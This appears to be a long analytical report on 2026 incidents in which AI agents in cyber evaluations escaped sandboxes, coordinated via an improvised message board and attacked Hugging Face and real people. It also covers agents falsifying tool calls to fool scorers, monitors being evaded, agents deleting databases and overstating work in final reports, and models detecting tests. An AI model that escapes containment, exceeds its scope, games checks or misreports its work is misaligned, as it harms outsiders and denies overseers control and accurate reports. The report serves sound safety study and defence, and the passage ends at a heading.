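| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and get online, May | Around 26 May, activity seen by an internal team | Leaders of incident response had not grasped its significance by 6 July | An internal team at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents take over the package server, 26 June | 27 June, alert about network scanning | 5 July, after the server failed | On-call staff, then incident responders |
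| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July at the latest, when Hugging Face disclosed it | 20 July, when OpenAI linked it to its own agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's responders |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | PyPI's removal of one package | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | None known before the review | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
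| AISI's agents target real people, 25–28 July | 28 July, alert about Tor traffic | 28 July, soon after the alert | AISI's security team |

The table suggests that alerts alone did not determine how quickly each organisation understood what had happened. OpenAI received an alert within a day of the agents taking over the package server, and AISI received one after about three days. But AISI's team read the agent's activity at once and stopped everything, while OpenAI allowed the run to continue. AISI also had an easier decision because it had found a malicious proposal on a public website, whereas OpenAI's evidence on 27 June came from inside its own research network.

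### Causes of the delays

All three organisations had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because these would have blocked the hacking the tests were meant to measure. OpenAI's agents also ran without its production system prompts and auto-review. These choices are defensible for a test, but they leave only containment and monitoring to prevent harm. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

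Other faults were mistakes. Irregular's environment had internet access when it should have had none. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope. OpenAI's test included tasks that were probably impossible, which made agents more likely to look for a way around them.

The failure of OpenAI's sandbox in July belongs in neither group, because the agents got past it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The sandbox would still have stopped an agent that tried to open an ordinary website by mistake.

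The safeguards that failed silently depended on work that people did not do. Anthropic's prompts stated in every run that there was no internet access, which was reliable only if someone had checked the connection. Neither company had successfully checked it, and the prompt read the same whether the connection was open or closed. Anthropic also saved every transcript, but most went unread, and nothing in the growing archive showed this.

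OpenAI's on-call system relied on whoever answered an alert to recognise dangerous behaviour and tell the right people. It failed on 27 June in a way that a log of response times would not have shown. Staff investigated the alert, but what they learned about the message board did not reach the leaders who could have connected it with the events of May and early July.

### What the prompts put out of scope

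The agents at OpenAI and AISI received different instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym prompts clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw when attacking its target, and included a warning that it would fail the task if it used another approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

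AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving anyone or using the internet against real people. It says such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. Anthropic told its agents in their prompts that there was no internet access, but did not specify which systems they could attack.

An explicit rule therefore did not prevent the attack at OpenAI, though it may have deterred some agents. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs, about 1,200 used the message board. Better instructions might also have helped at AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a false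 claim gives the agent a reason to think the websites it reaches are simulated.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of a simulation. If that fully explained the incidents, cutting off internet access would solve the problem.

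Anthropic withdrew this view on 9 September, after a longer investigation. It wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs. Besides the open connection, it now blames two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited what it had seen. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm to real people, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real than Mythos 5 had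 been during the run.

AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the evaluation. It often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

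One weakness of these experiments is that a model in a simulated copy is right to conclude that nobody in it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, because Mythos 5 also used a simulation as its justification when its targets were real.

Anthropic still believes that sealing the test environments would have prevented the incidents. This is compatible with its later view, because sealing them would not have changed the model's behaviour. But most customers connect their agents to the internet on purpose, so they can't rely on sealing.

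### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. It says its cyber safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe, and Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, Codex's production harness and system prompt reduced the rate at which the model attacked infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of the original rate.

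The cyber safeguards are the least reassuring of the three, because the instructions for an ExploitGym task explicitly call for an attack, and a classifier can block the task based on those instructions alone. If an agent repairing a booking form began attacking a server, its instructions would contain no such warning. Anthropic's test of its own cyber classifiers partly addresses this problem. The classifiers blocked the three main incidents almost immediately because of the instructions, but they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript when Anthropic scored only the agents' actions.

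The Codex result is more relevant to ordinary use, but OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The attack also involved hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, and even a low rate of attacks per agent could produce some attacks among tens of thousands of agents.

The independent review can't settle the matter. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed that it would not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI responded. The reviewers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had access to about 1,300 full transcripts but relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge they might not have noticed if the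 model had misled them.

METR has argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. It later agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The terms give METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allow employees to share confidential information.

A more general criticism is that companies test their newest models without production safeguards. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. Even if OpenAI's claim about its products is correct, it doesn't address this criticism, because the model behind most of the attack was never meant to become a product.

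### The 30-minute rule and other changes

OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors also examine the agent's actions. OpenAI wants to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

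This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Now a run should stop unless the responders can show that it is safe. If OpenAI meets both targets, at most an hour will pass between detecting a severe problem and pausing the run. That would have been useful on 11 July, when the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. UTC but did not run commands on its servers until 4:07 p.m. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

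The rule still depends on how responders judge the alert. The staff on call in June knew that the scanning came from a hacking test, and under the new rule they might have called it a false alarm well within the 30 minutes. Anthropic found this kind of error in its training process, where human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. To leave less to responders' judgement, OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond quickly, for example because they are asleep.

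Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent has already stopped when the alert arrives. When partners test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic also requires them to check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable and monitor runs as they happen.

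AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions outside an evaluation's scope. It is also adding tighter network controls and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### How reliable automated monitors are

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. It reports that the new blocking classifier catches such behaviour reliably, but it built that classifier with those incidents in mind. The results are more informative for two older monitors: the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage.

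| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% | About 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% | No figure |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to detect the incident | None |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The classifier in auto mode never receives the agent's explanations, which may be why it did much better on this transcript.

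Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the internal research model's transcript. The offline monitor detected that incident only because the model wrote about the harm it was causing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that found monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

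One solution would be to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either run finds a problem. On these transcripts, that would have caught all three incidents. It would also produce more false alarms, and three transcripts are too few to show whether the extra alarms would be worth it.

Monitors also need an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for the falsification remained visible. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those monitors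 use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

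Models have usually needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), suggest this is changing. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

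AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

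A company can test its monitoring by staging an incident at 3 a.m. and timing how long the agent keeps running. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. A staged incident is a good test of whether the alert reaches someone who stops the run, but a weaker test of whether the monitor would detect a real agent's misconduct, because AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

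## Final reports in place of reading the work

When no monitor raises an alert, the user's last protection is often the report the agent writes when it finishes. Most people read nothing else from a long run, so they rely on this report to decide whether to accept the work.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can judge the work by reading the reply. When an agent tells a hotel owner "I fixed the booking form and all tests pass," the work was done elsewhere, and the owner can't verify the claim by reading it more carefully. Anyone who accepts the report assumes that the agent has described its actions accurately. A mistake in the report can also spread, because another agent that takes over the job often starts from it.

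### Replit in July 2025

Replit runs a service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing it and posting about the results. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. According to Fortune, the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

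When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and attributed it to panic over empty query results. Like the PocketOS "confession", that explanation isn't evidence of a motive. The agent also wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. Lemkin found on 19 July that the rollback restored all the records, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*.

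The agent had also invented data. The OECD incident database entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes this as an attempt to cover up the error. The invented data made the record false, but it doesn't establish that the agent meant to hide the error. The entry also calls the data loss permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data.

The agent's false statement about the rollback may have resulted from missing information. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes, but the agent gained direct access to Replit's documentation only afterwards, in an update that Replit (2025) announced on 1 August. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was never lost. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he "would have challenged that".

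Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund, SFist (2025) reported. Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for development and live data, according to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*. Replit began separating the two, improved its restore function and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, whatever it reports, but only the access to documentation makes its statements more likely to be true.

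This is an early case, and models have changed a great deal since. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on newer models. Of eleven findings about sycophancy and deception, six had largely disappeared by September 2026. One agent's behaviour in July 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

### How often reports are wrong in 2026

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on five review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. In each job, the agent had to review a set of files and report how it had scoped the review. The files fit within every model's context window, so the agents could have read them all. Software then checked which files' contents had reached the agent. This check was lenient, counting a file as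 read if a single distinctive line from it had reached the agent.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Another model compared each of these runs' final reports with its list of unread files and sorted the runs into three groups.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
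| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

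These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because agents did not reliably make false claims on simpler ones, so an agent fixing one line of code may well report more accurately.

The figure is lower in real projects, but still substantial. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of the agents' reports, taken from developers' conversations, against the records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. The share of individual claims that were wrong is lower, because one was enough for a report to count. The developers worked on public projects and had chosen to publish their logs, so the result could differ for companies' private code.

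The researchers separately analysed 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded. In about 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what the work achieved, though it had often made real progress. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In another, an agent reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" when the health check described the previous version.

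Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Those users were there to object, but after an unattended run the error stays until somebody notices it, and other agents may build on it in the meantime.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents. Nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be above 10%. An agent can also admit a disaster accurately but be wrong about whether it is reversible, as Replit's agent was.

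Research write-ups are harder to check because the reader may have to repeat an experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new training method. The results were compared with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

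Both models' write-ups reported better results than that. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Both had recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, but Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reader who checked every sentence could still have been misled.

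### Error, omission and deception

A misleading report can come from an honest mistake, an omission or deception, in which the model reports something as true while representing it as false. Comparing the report with the transcript can show whether it states something false or leaves something out, but generally can't show whether a false statement is a mistake or deception, because the words are the same in both cases. Smyth and colleagues deliberately measured only whether the report matched the work and made no claim about intent.

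Epoch AI's transcripts are better evidence of what a model had noticed. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so ignorance can't explain why its write-up said so little about them. Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

A model may oversell its work without intending to mislead, because it misjudges how new the work is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Such misjudgment explains less of the overselling in Epoch AI's test, where the models' own reasoning showed that they were borrowing.

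Anthropic has also used a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into short descriptions. When someone asked Mythos 5 about an image that was missing, it described the image in detail, and the tool's descriptions of its internal state repeatedly referred to fabrication. This is suggestive, but Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can be made up and don't reliably reveal what a model is thinking. In another case, Mythos 5 found a finished solution in a project's history, copied from it and didn't mention this in its final report. It hadn't been forbidden to use the solution, but a user judging the quality of the work would have wanted to know.

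For someone reading the report in the morning, whether an error is a false statement or an omission matters more than the model's intent, because a reader can check a false statement against a record but may not notice that something was left out. Asking the agent to describe its coverage is sensible but not enough. Smyth and colleagues asked, and 213 reports still left out the gap.

### Whether reports have become more honest

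There is a reasonable case that final reports have become more honest. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, records "dramatic reductions" in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though those flags cover much more than false reports.

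This case rests mostly on developers' tests of their own models, and good results in one test don't carry over to every kind of work. Despite its 4.6%, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues. Anthropic's June card contains a similar contrast. Mythos 5 missed only one question in a test of whether it investigates code thoroughly. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions of everyday internal use, it found that the model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

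The trend has also been uneven. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert things it knew were false.

Training for honest reports has also had limited success. To correct false claims by its earlier model o3, OpenAI gave it impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews. They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward work that only looks finished, because a grader who sees just a confident summary can't tell whether the work was done.

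### Checks that do not rely on the report

A user can check a report without rereading the whole run by comparing it with something the agent didn't write.

Tests are the most direct way to compare an agent's report with its work, provided the agent can't edit them. *Claude Fable 5 missed a bug that Sonnet 4.6 caught* copied hidden tests into the project only after the agent had finished. The tests operated a real browser and checked what appeared on the screen, but they could catch only the faults their author had thought of.

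A second approach is to record the state of the system before the run and compare it with the state afterwards. The same developer computed a hash of each protected file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and threw out any run in which one had changed. Someone could also compare the number of bookings in a database or the emails in a sent folder. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash's owner exposed a false report of a deletion by opening the mailbox. The comparison has to include the place where the result should appear. The agent that reported "Done" had uploaded its work, but not to the intended destination, and only a check there would have shown that it was missing.

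Logs show what the agent ran and when. The harness or another program should write them and store them where the agent has no write access, because agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests falsified some of the tool calls in their transcripts. Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the work succeeded, since a command can finish without achieving what the user wanted.

Finally, a person can pick some runs at random and compare each report with the work. This can catch problems that nobody wrote a test for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors read the resulting papers and rejected both.

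Software can help the reviewer decide where to look. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers measured these rates against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the detector may share their errors.

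### A report that "all tests pass"

Suppose the hotel's web-design firm has 48 tests for the booking form, one of which tries to book 29 February 2028. The agent can't make that test pass, so it marks the test as skipped and runs the other 47 at 2:10 a.m. At 2:25 it edits the date code once more and finishes. It reports that all tests pass. The agent may have read the test results carelessly or done something worse, but the firm can find the problem without knowing which.

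| Check | What it reveals | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Run the firm's protected copy of the tests on the finished code | The February test fails, so the form is still broken | The agent had switched that test off |
| Compare the files before and after | The agent changed a test file, which the repair gave it no reason to touch | Whether any tests ran |
| Read the harness's log | 47 tests passed and one was skipped, and the agent edited the code afterwards without testing it again | Whether the form works |
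| Review one run in ten at random | All of this, if the reviewer picks this run | This run, nine times out of ten |

Random review is better at catching behavior that an agent repeats. If the agent skipped an awkward test in a fifth of its runs, a reviewer who read 20 runs chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.8²⁰).

Suppose the agent had fixed the bug and all 48 tests had passed on the final code. The report would be true, but guests still couldn't book 29 February if the agent had never published the new version. The firm could find that out in a minute by trying to book that date on the live site.

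## Safety tests built for short conversations

The hotel's web-design firm can check the agent's work after each run. Long before that, the developer tested the model and decided it was safe enough to release. In a simple safety test, the model answers a fixed set of prompts, such as 1,000 requests for help with crimes. A person or another model marks each reply as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share marked safe. OpenAI runs fixed tests like this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour.

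Anyone who relies on a safety score from short conversations to judge an unattended agent assumes that short exchanges represent real use, that a model tested alone will behave the same way in a team, and that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. They also assume that the test itself can't hurt anyone, which was true when the models being tested produced only text.

Models with tools often carry out requests they would refuse in chat. Adding tools to a safety test helps catch this, but the results can still be misleading if the test runs are much shorter than real ones.

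### Small error rates in long runs

Suppose a model has a probability p of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance that it takes no harmful action in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01%, a run of 5,000 steps has about a 39% chance of including at least one harmful action.

| Steps in the run | Chance of harm if p is 0.01% | Chance of harm if p is 0.001% |
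|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 39% |

One bad reply in 10,000 is tolerable in chat, but in an unattended run the harness carries out the bad step like any other.

A test of ordinary size can't detect an error rate this low. A model with a 0.01% error rate would pass all of 1,000 one-step tests 90% of the time. Even with a perfect score on those tests, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate a run of 5,000 steps is almost certain to include a harmful action. To show that fewer than 1% of such runs go wrong, a developer would need about 1.5 million error-free one-step tests or about 300 error-free full runs. Testing full runs is better because the result holds even if the steps within a run are not independent.

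Errors within a run are usually not independent. An agent that misreads an instruction at step 40 may act on the misreading for the rest of the run. Suppose each run has 5,000 steps and 0.01% of all steps are harmful. If errors were independent, 39% of runs would contain at least one harmful action. Now suppose all the errors come from 2% of runs, in which a misunderstanding makes one step in 200 harmful. Those runs average 25 harmful actions each, and the other 98% have none. Only 2% of runs then contain any harm, although the total number of harmful actions is the same.

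AISI's July incident shows this kind of clustering. Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions occurred in only nine of its 43 runs, but would have affected about 14 if they had been spread at random. AISI traces most of the behaviour to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

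Clustering makes a single run less risky than the formula predicts, but it also makes bad runs easier to miss in testing. If 2% of runs go wrong, a developer who tests 50 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. After release, the same misunderstanding may affect many customers at once, because they all use the same model.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

The formula also treats every step as equally risky, but OpenAI's evidence from ExploitGym suggests that the risk depends heavily on the task. When OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

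Agents were also more likely to use the message board at higher levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model writes while working through a problem. Some agents had far larger reasoning allowances than OpenAI's products offer. Part of the increase in board use could occur even if the risk per step stayed the same, because an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board. But OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working, which suggests that the risk per step rises when legitimate attempts keep failing.

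Training can reinforce this habit. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time. It received the reward for completing the task.

AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. But in some of the July runs, agents targeted outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks don't explain all of this behavior.

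A test with only solvable tasks would miss this behaviour, and customers often give agents impossible jobs without knowing it. If the hotel's payment provider has closed its account, no change to the booking form will make payments work. A chatbot would suggest a fix, the owner would try it, and both would soon run out of ideas. An agent working overnight has hours to look for another way to collect the guests' payments. Tests for unattended agents should therefore include impossible jobs and pass an agent that stops and explains why it can't finish.

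### Teams of agents

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but businesses increasingly have several work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming jobs. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

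With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's score from the single agent's score, or from the same team's score on the other job.

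Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer on a team had one part of the program to write. Teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, and less often discovered that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points.

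That analysis can't prove the cause by itself, and it relies on a Claude model that labelled the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out. The explanation also fits the recommender less well. The researchers got better evidence by changing how the team was organised. They told the project manager to write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Together, these two changes brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents and mostly closed the gap on the recommender. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

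All the teams used Claude models, so other developers' models may behave differently. Because the goals conflicted, the gap partly reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost, not just careless work. Developers also normally want an agent to stick to its assigned part, since agents that take the initiative can cause harm too. But in an unattended team, no person is there to notice a problem that falls between two agents' assignments.

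### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend, including when it has a chance to misbehave.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, reject it, and carry on as usual. It can also believe it is in a test and still behave normally. Anthropic encourages this in its published principles for Claude, asking the model to act as if the consequences may be real. The 96% figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. But it means that only about 40 cases in a test of 1,000 would provide any evidence of how the model behaves when it has no such suspicion.

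Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real runs, it will misbehave in 8.2% of them. These percentages are invented apart from the 96%, but they show how a test can underestimate misbehaviour in ordinary use.

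Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested affects models' behaviour. When Anthropic examined models' internal activity during its automated audits, this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the score for the effect of awareness.

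Earlier experiments suggest that models tend to behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on real people by claiming that they were part of a simulation, so some models may behave worse when they believe nothing is real. Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model probably knew what the evaluators were looking for.

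Reading a model's written reasoning reveals its suspicion that it is being tested only if the suspicion appears there. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. With that access, they can look for awareness missing from the written reasoning and adjust the model's internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes.

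Long agent tests are harder to disguise as real use than chat tests, which need only a believable message. The agent's files, inbox and websites must stay consistent for hours, and any contradiction between them can reveal the test. Using real websites and accounts would solve this, but it would also let the agent target real people and companies, as agents did in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's cybersecurity tests. Evaluators have responded by isolating their tests more tightly, which is sensible but may make the tests easier to recognise.

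### What developers disclose

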